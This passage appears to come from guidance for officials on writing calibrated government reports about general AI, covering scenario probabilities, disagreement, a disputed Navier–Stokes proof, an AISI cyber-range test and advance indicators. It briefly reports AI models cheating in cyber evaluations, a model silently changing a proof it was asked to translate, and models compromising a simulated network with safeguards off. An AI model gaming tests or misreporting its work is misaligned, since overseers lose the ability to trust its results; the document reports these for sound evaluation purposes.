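| Progress Slows | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Progress Continues | 40% | 40% | 61% |
| Progress Accelerates | 10% | 60% | 23% |

Different starting numbers would give a different result, but with any reasonable choice, the scenario in which progress stalls at 2025 levels would lose nearly all its probability. A set of scenarios without probabilities would still describe it only as "plausible".

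A government body can keep using scenarios to test plans and still give probabilities for the capability levels they assume. Each scenario should have a date and a result that would lead the body to withdraw it. If Hobbs and colleagues had written "withdraw this scenario if a leading model's time horizon passes eight hours", readers would have known within weeks of publication to drop it.

### How to report disagreement

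"Experts disagree" is true of almost every question about general AI and doesn't help a minister decide what to do. Authors should first check whether the two sides disagree about facts. For example, the dispute over whether general AI has already arrived may come down to different definitions, in which case the report should give a verdict under each. Disputes over whether to slow AI development belong in the policy chapter.

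If the disagreement is about the world, the report should name the fact or assumption that divides the sides. Hobbs and colleagues do this well in an annex on their interviews. The first three columns of the table below summarise that annex, and the last suggests a result that would strengthen one side's case.

| Question | Some experts expect | Others expect | Result that would favour the first group |
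|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI carry out long projects? | Gains on short problems will extend to long-range planning | They won't extend to complex, changing situations | Reliable success on untidy month-long projects, with people judging the whole result |
| Can AI keep learning? | Better versions of current memory methods will be enough | Developers will need new inventions | A model that uses current methods learns an unfamiliar job as well as a new employee |
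| Can AI be truly creative? | More reinforcement learning and longer tasks will produce it | Current designs rule it out | A model with a current design repeatedly produces original work outside fields where a computer can check answers |

Experts sometimes disagree about something other than what readers would expect. The UN panel cites a survey in which economists and other experts forecast AI's effect on US productivity. Most of their disagreement remained when they all assumed the same rate of AI progress, so they differed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI. An official who reported that economists are split over whether AI will advance would have misdescribed the disagreement.

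False balance means giving two positions equal space when the evidence for them is unequal. A report shouldn't set an AI's computer-checked proof beside a professor's opinion that AI can't do original mathematics and leave the reader to choose. But the same professor may be right that success in mathematics won't carry over to running a company, and that view deserves space because nobody has good evidence against it. The space each claim gets should depend on the evidence for it, however famous or numerous its supporters are.

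Forced consensus is a fault in which authors weaken a sentence until nobody objects to it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion. They also advise authors to decide early which findings need a collective view and which should show a range of views, before anyone knows who would benefit from the choice. ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

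A useful report of disagreement could describe the dispute over Anthropic's faster progress like this: "METR and one of its critics, Tadepalli, agree that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and Tadepalli attributes less than half. They differ over how much Anthropic's computing power for research has grown, which the company has not published. They could also differ over whether to credit AI for computing power that was worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. Anthropic's figures would narrow the first difference but not the second."

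### Rewriting an overstated sentence

The UN panel's line about rapid progress toward "ultimately, self-improving systems" combines a claim about the present with a forecast, so the first step is to separate them, and the second is to define "self-improving". AI already helps people write the code for new models, which some would call self-improvement. A stricter and more useful definition would require an AI system to design and train a more capable successor without human help.

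The next step is to collect the evidence for each half, the present and the future. For the present, the evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. It rates as medium because METR saw internal data, but from only one company, which removed much of that data from the published version. Agreement is also medium, since critics accept the speed-up but dispute its cause. Together, these ratings support medium confidence. For the future, the evidence is limited. METR found that AI still needs human help with the most important parts of training, and nobody knows how long that will last.

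The authors then set a date and write down their estimates separately. Suppose ten authors give chances between 10% and 60% for the end of 2028, with a median of 35%. That median is "unlikely" in ODNI's vocabulary but "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's, which is another reason to print the number. Finally, the authors say what would change the estimate.

The finding could read: "AI already helps improve AI. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. We have medium confidence that Anthropic's progress on these tasks has sped up. We think it unlikely (about 35%) that by the end of 2028 any developer will have an AI system that designs and trains a more capable successor without human help. Our individual estimates ranged from 10%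 to 60%. We have low confidence in this forecast because it depends on obstacles that nobody has measured. We would raise the estimate if AI began to complete important research projects without human steering, and lower it if the speed-up disappeared on new tests."

### Rewriting a dismissive sentence

Hobbs and colleagues write that "AI systems lag humans in creativity" and in solving problems unlike those in their training data. They also state as fact that the cause is AI's reliance on statistical patterns in that data. The sentence gives no date for the comparison and treats creativity as a single ability.

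The annex is more exact, so a new report can begin by restoring its detail. On standard tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a household object, AI matched or beat people in the number and originality of its ideas. It did worse at producing varied ideas and at judging which ones were original. Those results date from 2025 or earlier.

The report's authors then look for newer evidence that could contradict the sentence, and they find the Navier–Stokes solution. Under the IPCC's rules, a finding with overwhelming evidence needs no "likely" or "high confidence", and a computer-checked proof qualifies. Adding a cautious phrase would make the report less accurate. The proof doesn't settle whether AI can be equally original where no computer can check the answer, and METR's few tests of such work gave mixed results. The report's authors should cut the claim about the cause or present it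 as one side of a dispute, since the experts in the annex disagree about it.

The rewritten finding could be: "AI can produce original solutions to some very hard problems. In September 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a computer checked the proof. In tests up to 2025, AI had at least as many original ideas as people, but its ideas were less varied. We have low confidence that AI still lags behind skilled people on open-ended creative work, because there are few recent tests. We report this despite the weak evidence because much professional work is of this kind. We would withdraw this finding if, across several fields, judges who did not know which work came from AI rated the AI work as highly as work by experienced professionals."

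## Checking a disputed claim from a leading laboratory

Many of the most important claims about AI now reach officials as company announcements, including OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An official who has to respond within days may be tempted to accept or reject such a claim whole. Usually, though, some parts of it are certain, others depend on the company's word, and a few are guesses. This procedure separates them:

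1. Copy the claim word for word, with its date, and note what evidence the company has published.
2. Split it into statements that could be true or false separately.
3. For each statement, name who could check it and find out whether they have.
4. Record what the checkers could see, and what the company held back.
5. Find out what people contributed, what the work cost and how many other attempts failed.
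6. Only then ask what the claim shows about general ability.

The government body then labels each statement as proved, measured by outsiders, reported by the company, disputed or untested. It addresses the question about general ability last because answering that first could easily bias how it judges the rest of the evidence.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they do. It first described the result on a press call, without publishing the proof, as The Next Web pointed out. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just published proofs of related results that anyone could check. An official writing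 that day should have labelled OpenAI's result "company's account". The label would have changed once OpenAI posted its paper and a computer-checkable version of the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes both.

| Statement | Who can check it | Label in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under a smooth force, the equations can produce infinite speed | Anyone who can run the proof checker | Proved |
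| OpenAI's written paper is correct at every step | Specialists in fluid equations | Company's account |
| About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours | Someone with OpenAI's records | Company's account |
| OpenAI did not use Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work | Someone with OpenAI's records and training data | Disputed |
| The same system can do equally original work that no computer can check | Testers with access to the model | Untested |

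OpenAI used Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and the rules of logic. But people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Someone could change the theorem or add a convenient axiom. One contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* therefore recommends fixed "challenge files", so that everyone proves the same statement. OpenAI's code comes with instructions for a check of this kind. An official can ask two mathematicians with no ties to the company to read the statement and run the check, which doesn't require reading the whole proof.

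They have to read the statement closely, because the official problem has four possible answers. Under A and B, the fluid always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, it can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D, as it explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A report would exaggerate the result if it said OpenAI's agents had shown a fluid breaking down by itself, but would understate it by calling it a technicality because of the force, since the official problem allows one. Real water can't reach infinite speed in any case, because it is made of molecules, while the equations treat it as continuous.

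Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, removed the force in November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks that proof and two others by how well people have digested them. The best understood is a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, also break down with no outside force. The new Navier–Stokes proof is readable in principle but needs rewriting. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, exists only as an enormous piece of Lean code that an internal AI model generated. An official can call all three results proved, but they differ in how much mathematicians have learned from them so far.

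A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof published with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 with a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), so Lean's acceptance of the result did not confirm the original argument.

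Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The final theorem still passed Lean's check, so the weaker estimate was enough. They accept that the theorem is correct and take no position on whether the paper is correct. An official should do the same, and cite the Lean proof for the theorem rather than for each claim in the paper.

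The prize also causes confusion. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize problem, requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to TVP World. OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. Those rules govern an award, so an official should not use them as grounds for calling the problem unsolved until 2028.

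### What people contributed and what it cost

OpenAI says that its agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. If 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, their combined time would have been 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. A report should give enough detail for readers to see both the elapsed time and the total agent time.

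The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost about $3.3 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. The $3.3 million excludes model training and staff salaries.

The staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. After about 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own results. A report can therefore defensibly say that AI agents found the proof under human direction, but not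 that AI solved the problem alone.

The main strategy also predates the agents. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built solutions out of infinitely many layers, each well behaved, that together produce infinite speed. The layers' combined force was not smooth, so these solutions did not solve the official problem. OpenAI's agents and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge seem to have overcome that obstacle. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and says that it follows a strategy closely related to this earlier work. Relying on earlier work is no reason to dismiss the result, since human mathematicians do it too. But the result is much stronger evidence that AI can finish an extremely hard research programme than that it can start one.

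The record should also include failed attempts. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, but announced solutions only for Navier–Stokes and Euler. These results don't give a success rate, because staff moved agents off the other problems before finding out what the agents could do on them. An official should ask for the full list of problems and the time spent on each.

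### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge used OpenAI's products, among others, in their unpublished work, and Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from that work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It admits that it started work after hearing a rumour about the pair, and that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Live Science reports a firmer denial from OpenAI, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

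None of this affects the mathematics, because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever had the idea. It matters somewhat for judging how original the AI's work was, since a model that had learned from the pair's drafts would have had less to discover. An independent reviewer could narrow the dispute by examining the training data, the dates of each version of the model and the agents' messages. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, which would help but would not reveal what the model had learned in training.

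A report on general AI doesn't need to decide who deserves the credit. It should describe the disagreement in two or three sentences and leave the rest to mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identifies a different concern for people who run research programmes, which is whether scientists can safely use these tools for unpublished discoveries. That question belongs in a chapter on policy.

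### From a proof to other kinds of work

A proof checker makes it practical to run thousands of agents at once. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a correct answer, about ten should succeed, and at least one almost certainly will. The checker can discard the 9,990 or so wrong answers automatically. If the task is to write a plan for reforming a hospital, somebody has to read all 10,000 plans and may not recognise the ten good ones. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so they were not independent, but a proof checker could still discard their wrong answers automatically.

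The proof provides little evidence about how well the model plans hospitals. Careful reasoning over a long problem may well help there too, but an official needs separate tests with human judges to find out.

The finding could read: "In September 2026, AI agents directed by OpenAI's staff solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, and a computer checked the proof. The agents built on a strategy published by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents took 88 hours, but we have not seen its records. The result shows that AI can do original work of the highest difficulty when a computer can check the answer. We have low confidence that this ability extends to work that only people can judge. We would raise our confidence if the same model did equally well in blind comparisons with experts in several such fields."

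### An official report on a simulated network

By contrast, the results that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 1 December 2026 were for models it doesn't sell. It had tested them on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it built in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Immediately after naming the models that succeeded and the one that failed, AISI disclosed that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform.

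That placement is worth copying because a reader who quotes the result will probably see the condition too, which was not true of JASON's 2017 remarks on self-driving cars.

The phrase "every completed run" is also accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. All the runs used the same network, so they provide much less evidence about other networks.

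Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two more conditions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. All three conditions probably made success easier, and each suggests a further test.

| Condition | What it leaves unknown | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Whether customers could get the same result | Repeat with the public version |
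| No active defenders | Whether a security team would notice and stop the model | Repeat with a trained team on duty |
| Setup error | How much the extra access helped | Correct the error and repeat |
| One network | Whether the result holds elsewhere | Use several networks from different builders |

The conditions don't make the result trivial. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the error alone was not enough to succeed. The network also had stronger security than the one a model first defeated in April, and it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI had acknowledged in July that its networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, so outsiders already knew about some of these limits.

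In light of the July posts, an official should also ask AISI how it checked that the December successes were genuine. AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

News reports used the most striking figures. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the quickest run's time in the title. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while AISI gave a median cost of $168. The article's summary does mention that the safeguards were off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This is sensible even if the models would do worse against defenders, because a company that waits for certainty may have too little time to prepare. However, an official shouldn't count this advice as a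 second measurement.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a second measurement. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol challenges on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on "Easy" challenges (14% for Sol), 30% on "Medium" (15%) and 39% on "Hard" (17%). Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. The two testers agree that Astra is much better than Sol, but it still failed often in Irregular's tests. Both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for AI.

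From this evidence, an official could write: "In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a simulated company network in all 12 runs, without human help. The model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The test does not show what the public version could do to a defended network. We would withdraw this finding if the model usually failed after the institute corrected the error."

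### Claims that general AI has arrived

The best-known declarations of 2026 are still those of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Neither offered a definition or test, and both had a financial interest in being believed, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model.

No government appears to have declared that general AI exists. The US government uses the term "Super Intelligence" only as a name, and the British institute has said only that general AI is plausible in the coming years. The lack of a declaration is only weak evidence that general AI has not arrived, because no government has the job of announcing it.

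OpenAI's most specific evidence was Astra's score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. That score supports a claim of general AI only if Astra earned it, the test measures what it is supposed to, and success on the test represents most cognitive work. ARC Prize confirmed the score, but the last condition is not met, as ARC Prize itself has warned. Even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

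When OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, it wrote that AI was in "the next period of AI progress", a claim nobody can test. It did not claim to have achieved general AI, although the model behind the proof was stronger than Astra.

Denials need the same checks. Shane Legg, who called the declarations premature, works for a competitor. But under his test for minimal AGI, a critic can support that denial by finding one ordinary mental task that Astra can't do. An official can't check a bare assertion that AI "doesn't really think."

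An official can write to the people who make either kind of claim and ask which system they mean, which definition they use and what result would change their minds. The report should print the answers or note that none came: "Leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI have said that general AI has arrived. They did not give a definition or a test, so we cannot confirm or reject the claim as they made it. We assess the leading models under our own definitions instead."

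### Unreleased models and secret evidence

OpenAI was still training its Navier–Stokes model when it announced the proof. A public report can treat the proof as established, because checking it doesn't require access to the model. OpenAI's description of the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" is harder to confirm. The proof supports that description for one kind of mathematics, but outsiders can't measure how often the model fails, how much help it needs or what it can do in other fields. The European Mathematical Society calls the lack of access a major problem for open science.

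Developers also choose which internal results to announce, and they have little reason to announce failures. An official should therefore treat a published success as the minimum that the best unreleased model can do at its best, not as evidence of how it usually performs. Describing the state of AI using only public models would understate it, since OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in September. A report can name the newest model its authors tested and the newest they know of, and give their evidence about the difference between the two.

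A government report should leave out rumours. OpenAI began its project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge, the source of the rumour, had not quite solved one. An official who repeated the rumour in the first days of September would have been wrong, even though OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem that same week.

Confidential results are more useful if a named outsider has seen them. METR's report on Anthropic is a good model, because METR disclosed how much the company had removed. An official who cites such a result should say who saw the full data, who decided what to remove and whether the tester still stands by the conclusion. If only the company has seen the data, the finding is the company's own account, however detailed.

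Classified evidence creates a further problem when it changes the body's estimate. Suppose public evidence supports a 20% chance that a rival country will build general AI by 2030, and intelligence raises the estimate to 40%. If the public report gives 20% and the classified annex gives 40%, the public will plan around a number that the body doesn't believe. The body should publish 40% if it safely can, and say that some of the evidence is secret.

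Sometimes the number itself would reveal too much, for example by letting the rival work out that somebody is watching its data centres. The government body can then publish the 20% with a note: "This estimate uses public evidence only and may differ from our full assessment." It should attach that note to every estimate on the subject, including those that the secret evidence doesn't change, so that the note doesn't reveal which ones do change. If the annex contains evidence of a secret project, the body must not write "we found no evidence" of one. It can instead write "We cannot discuss this in public", which is less informative but true.

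## Setting advance indicators, updating and correcting the report

An official who labels a laboratory's claim "untested" may have to change the label within weeks, and readers will want to know whether new evidence or a change of minister was the cause. They can tell only if officials set advance indicators, which are observable events named beforehand as evidence for or against a stated judgement. Without them, both enthusiasts and sceptics can explain away any result that contradicts their view.

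### What makes an indicator useful

An advance indicator must be an event that outsiders can observe, and authors must give a date by which they expect it. The event should be hard to game, and its failure to occur by that date should also be informative. Authors can check whether it would be with simple arithmetic before they publish.

Suppose the report's authors put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 20%, and their indicator is an AI agent that learns an unfamiliar office job over three months as well as a typical new employee. They think an agent will do this by the end of 2027 with 60% probability if general AI is coming by 2030, and with 10% probability if it isn't. If an agent succeeds, their estimate should rise to 60% (0.12/0.20). If none does, it should fall to 10% (0.08/0.80). A score above 95% on a mathematics benchmark would be a much weaker indicator if they considered it 99%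 likely with general AI coming by 2030 and 95% likely without. Such a score would raise their estimate only from 20% to 21%.

Reporting a failed test takes more care than reporting a passed one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a better tester might have got the model to do more. An official table should therefore define "not met" as "not yet demonstrated" and note how hard the testers tried.

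Developers are likely to game an indicator once a government publishes it, because they can train for it. The reporting body can publish the ability to be tested, the pass mark and the date, and have an auditor keep the tasks secret until the test.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) offers a practical way to find indicators. Newman wrote the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend, then listed what observers would see in one but not the other. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on "more or less all" of them in 2026. Some have appeared, such as very high scores on FrontierMath and continued rapid growth in spending on data centres. Others have not clearly appeared, including a technique that lets models keep learning on the job. In the slow scenario, he expected problems that take people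 more than a few hours to prove especially difficult for AI, and that scenario has also done badly. Because he dated his predictions, readers can now see that both scenarios need revision.

He also thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. METR's study of Anthropic suggests his doubt was justified, because more than half of the study's most informative evidence was removed.

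### The British institute's list of limitations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful official list of indicators so far. *Understanding AI Trajectories* lists eight limitations that still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work as of September 2025, with evidence that would indicate progress on each. To identify them, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. AISI's public summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six limitations.

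Most of the interviewees think that scaling up language models may be enough to produce general AI. AISI chose them because it wanted to study barriers in the near future, and it warns that they don't represent the full range of opinion. The list is more credible in one respect, because even people who expected fast progress thought these limitations were real. But they may have missed obstacles that a sceptic would consider fundamental. Their agreement about scaling also isn't evidence that it will work, since AISI selected them largely for that belief. Asking a second panel, made up of sceptics, to name the same number of indicators would correct much of this with little extra work.

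The first two columns below summarise AISI's list. The other two score it against the public evidence of December 2026.

| Limitation | Evidence of progress that AISI named | Status | Quality as an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Official wins in contests that computers can't grade, such as some essay prizes | Not shown | Poor: depends on contest rules |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks on METR's tests, and similar gains outside software | Met for software, ahead of the trend | Good, but needs a pass mark |
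| Complex environments | Success in field tests, such as running a small shop | Not shown | Good, but needs a human comparison |
| Reliability | Better results on long reasoning tasks and tests for false statements | Improving, with no pass mark to meet | Poor: partly repeats the task-length indicator |
| Adaptability | Better memory scores, and models that usefully update their own weights outside the laboratory | Not shown outside the laboratory | Mixed: the second part is much better |
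| Original insight | AI hypotheses that hold up more often, and AI-written papers in leading journals | Overtaken in mathematics, open elsewhere | Poor: journals are too slow |

Task length is the clearest success. AISI cited a doubling time of about seven months and projected that models would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030. At that rate, task length would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 8 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, reached about 40 hours. Continuing from GPT-5 at the seven-month rate, models would have reached a working month around March 2029, but more recent rates point to 2027. AISI's projection was too slow, yet nobody can mark it wrong, because 2027 is also "by 2030". A range such as "between mid-2028 and the end of 2029" would have been wrong if models reached that length either earlier or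 later.

The essay prize is a weaker choice. If organisers bar AI entries, the lack of an AI win means nothing, and if they allow them, a company can submit 500 essays and announce the one that wins. METR's tests of judgement, in which staff rate a model's work, are a better example. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) raises the harder objection that some computer work resists reliable automation because it depends on institutions, relationships and norms, and that this is a property of the work rather than a weakness of current models. If so, a model could give excellent advice in a blind test and still be unable to do the adviser's job. An official should record whether a system failed at such work or nobody let it try.

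For complex environments, AISI pointed to Project Vend, in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit, and to AI Village, where teams of agents attempt projects such as raising money for charity. These are the right kind of test, but a vending machine can lose money because of its location, so a person should run an identical machine with the same stock and budget for comparison. In Epoch AI's recent trial on ordinary assignments, no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

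Models have become more reliable. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives Claude Mythos a 99% success rate on four-minute tasks, compared with 29% for GPT-4 three years earlier. Small errors still add up over a long job, but a second check can catch many of them. If a model makes a mistake 10% of the time and an equally accurate check catches 90% of those mistakes, the error rate drops to about 1%, at twice the cost. This calculation doesn't hold if the checker tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes that the model makes.

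AISI's choice of evidence for reliability has two problems. Two of the benchmarks it named, HCAST and RE-Bench, supply tasks used to measure METR's time horizon, so one good result on those tasks could count as progress on two limitations. AISI also acknowledges that false statements may come from training that rewards confident answers, or from deliberate deception, so a model could make fewer of them without becoming more capable.

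Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that a better target is whether people can predict a system's failures. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict the result at three metres. We can't predict it from knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts, unless we also know how high the bar was. Employers can plan around weaknesses they foresee, so an official could turn this into an indicator by asking testers to predict which tasks a new model will fail and scoring their predictions.

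On adaptability, some interviewees thought general AI impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after release. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contains an unusually exact indicator for this. It predicts that the human effort needed to direct an AI agent will grow in proportion to the size of the task. The paper's stated refutation is a system in which the share of the work that is new to the agent falls as *t*<sup>−α</sup> over time *t* within a single task, with α above zero. As of March, no system had done this. But the condition is too easy to meet, because with α = 0.01 that share would fall by only 7% while the time spent grew a thousandfold. An α of 0.5 would be worth reporting to a minister, since the share would then halve each time the time spent quadrupled.

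A lack of original insight was the limitation on which most of AISI's interviewees agreed, and the one where events moved fastest. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the paper's cut-off date. A leading journal's acceptance of an AI-written paper would have been the wrong indicator to wait for, because peer review can take many months and a computer had already checked the proof. That indicator also depends on authors admitting how much AI wrote. For laboratory science, a better measure is the share of AI's hypotheses that experiments support, provided somebody lists all the hypotheses before the experiments begin.

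### How quickly a report goes out of date

At the recent doubling times of 3.6 to 6.6 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grows 3.5-fold to 10-fold in a year. If an annual report gave an up-to-date figure of 40 hours one January and the trend held, AI could complete tasks of 140 to 400 hours by the next January. Evidence is usually a few months old when a report is published. If it is three months old, then on the same trend the actual length will be 5 to 18 times the published figure just before the next edition appears.

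The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had this problem before its first full edition was published. Its main text mentions scientists who argued that AI still lacked people's capacity for abstract reasoning. By publication, OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had added a note. In the note, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, he described a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, himself included, "thought was out of reach until recently".

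Bengio's team then began publishing short updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered only safeguards and risk management, and described what had changed since January. It reported, for example, that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least 12. Publishing quickly is much easier when the subject is narrow and one person has final responsibility for the text.

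The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans something similar. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, it will publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, and an annual report in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The briefs will be more useful if the panel decides now which events will trigger one. Otherwise its 40 members may spend weeks debating whether something important has happened.

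Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is much slower, with a new panel and report every five years. According to Stanford HAI's *HAI Seminar The AI 100* (2026), the third report, due in November 2026 from a panel led by Michael Wooldridge, answers twelve standing questions and examines two subjects in depth. Asking the same questions each time lets readers compare answers over decades, which is hard to do with reports that change their chapters every year. But the second report came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, so generative AI went from a research preview to daily use by a large part of the world between two editions. Stanford HAI's news summary *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

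A government body can combine these schedules. It should review definitions and standing questions once a year and publish test results every three months. If checking takes a month, a task-length figure would be at most four months old when the next one replaced it, compared with 15 months in an annual report. By then it would be too low by a factor of at most about 2.2. When an indicator is met, the body should publish a one-page note within ten working days.

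### Correcting the record and scoring it

A correction log is a public list of every change to a published finding. It should separate errors, where the finding was wrong when published, from updates, where the finding was right but has since become outdated. Recording an error as an update hides a mistake, and the reverse makes sound work look careless. The entries below are for a hypothetical report but are based on real facts.

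| Original wording | Type | Corrected wording | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts see a 50% chance of general AI by 2050." | Error: left out a condition | "The median expert's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050." | Too high |
| "The best models score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3." | Update | "As of November 2026, the best score is 100% with adapted software and 81.2% with the standard setup." | Too low |
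| "GPT-6.2 Astra can break into company networks." | Error: too broad | "It compromised one simulated, undefended network in all 12 runs, with safeguards off." | Too high |

Each entry also needs a date, the name of whoever found the problem, and a list of the other findings that relied on the old wording. The body should keep every old edition online with the corrections marked.

The last column lets outsiders test for bias. If a report were equally likely to err in either direction, 16 or more of 20 independent corrections would point the same way only about 1% of the time. Corrections often share a cause, so such an imbalance doesn't prove bias, but the government body should have to explain it.

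Each new edition should open with a score for the previous one. Where the authors gave probabilities, they can publish Brier scores and check whether about 80% of the findings they called 80% likely came true. An outsider the authors named beforehand should mark the other findings as "held", "overtaken", "wrong" or "impossible to score". Findings that are impossible to score should count against the report because they were badly drafted. By this rule, AISI would lose marks for most of its indicators, which lack a date or a pass mark, though it deserves credit for publishing a list that others can score.

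### Rules against selective quotation

A correct finding can mislead when only part of it is quoted. According to DIGIT, when the British government announced AISI's first trends report, it said that safeguards were improving but that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. A company could accurately quote only the improvement, and a campaigner only the vulnerability.

Authors can make a finding harder to misrepresent by putting its most important condition in the same sentence and giving it a number and date that others must cite. A short official summary also helps journalists on a deadline. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains what the report is for and how the government will use it. A better factsheet would also list three or four conclusions that the evidence does not support.

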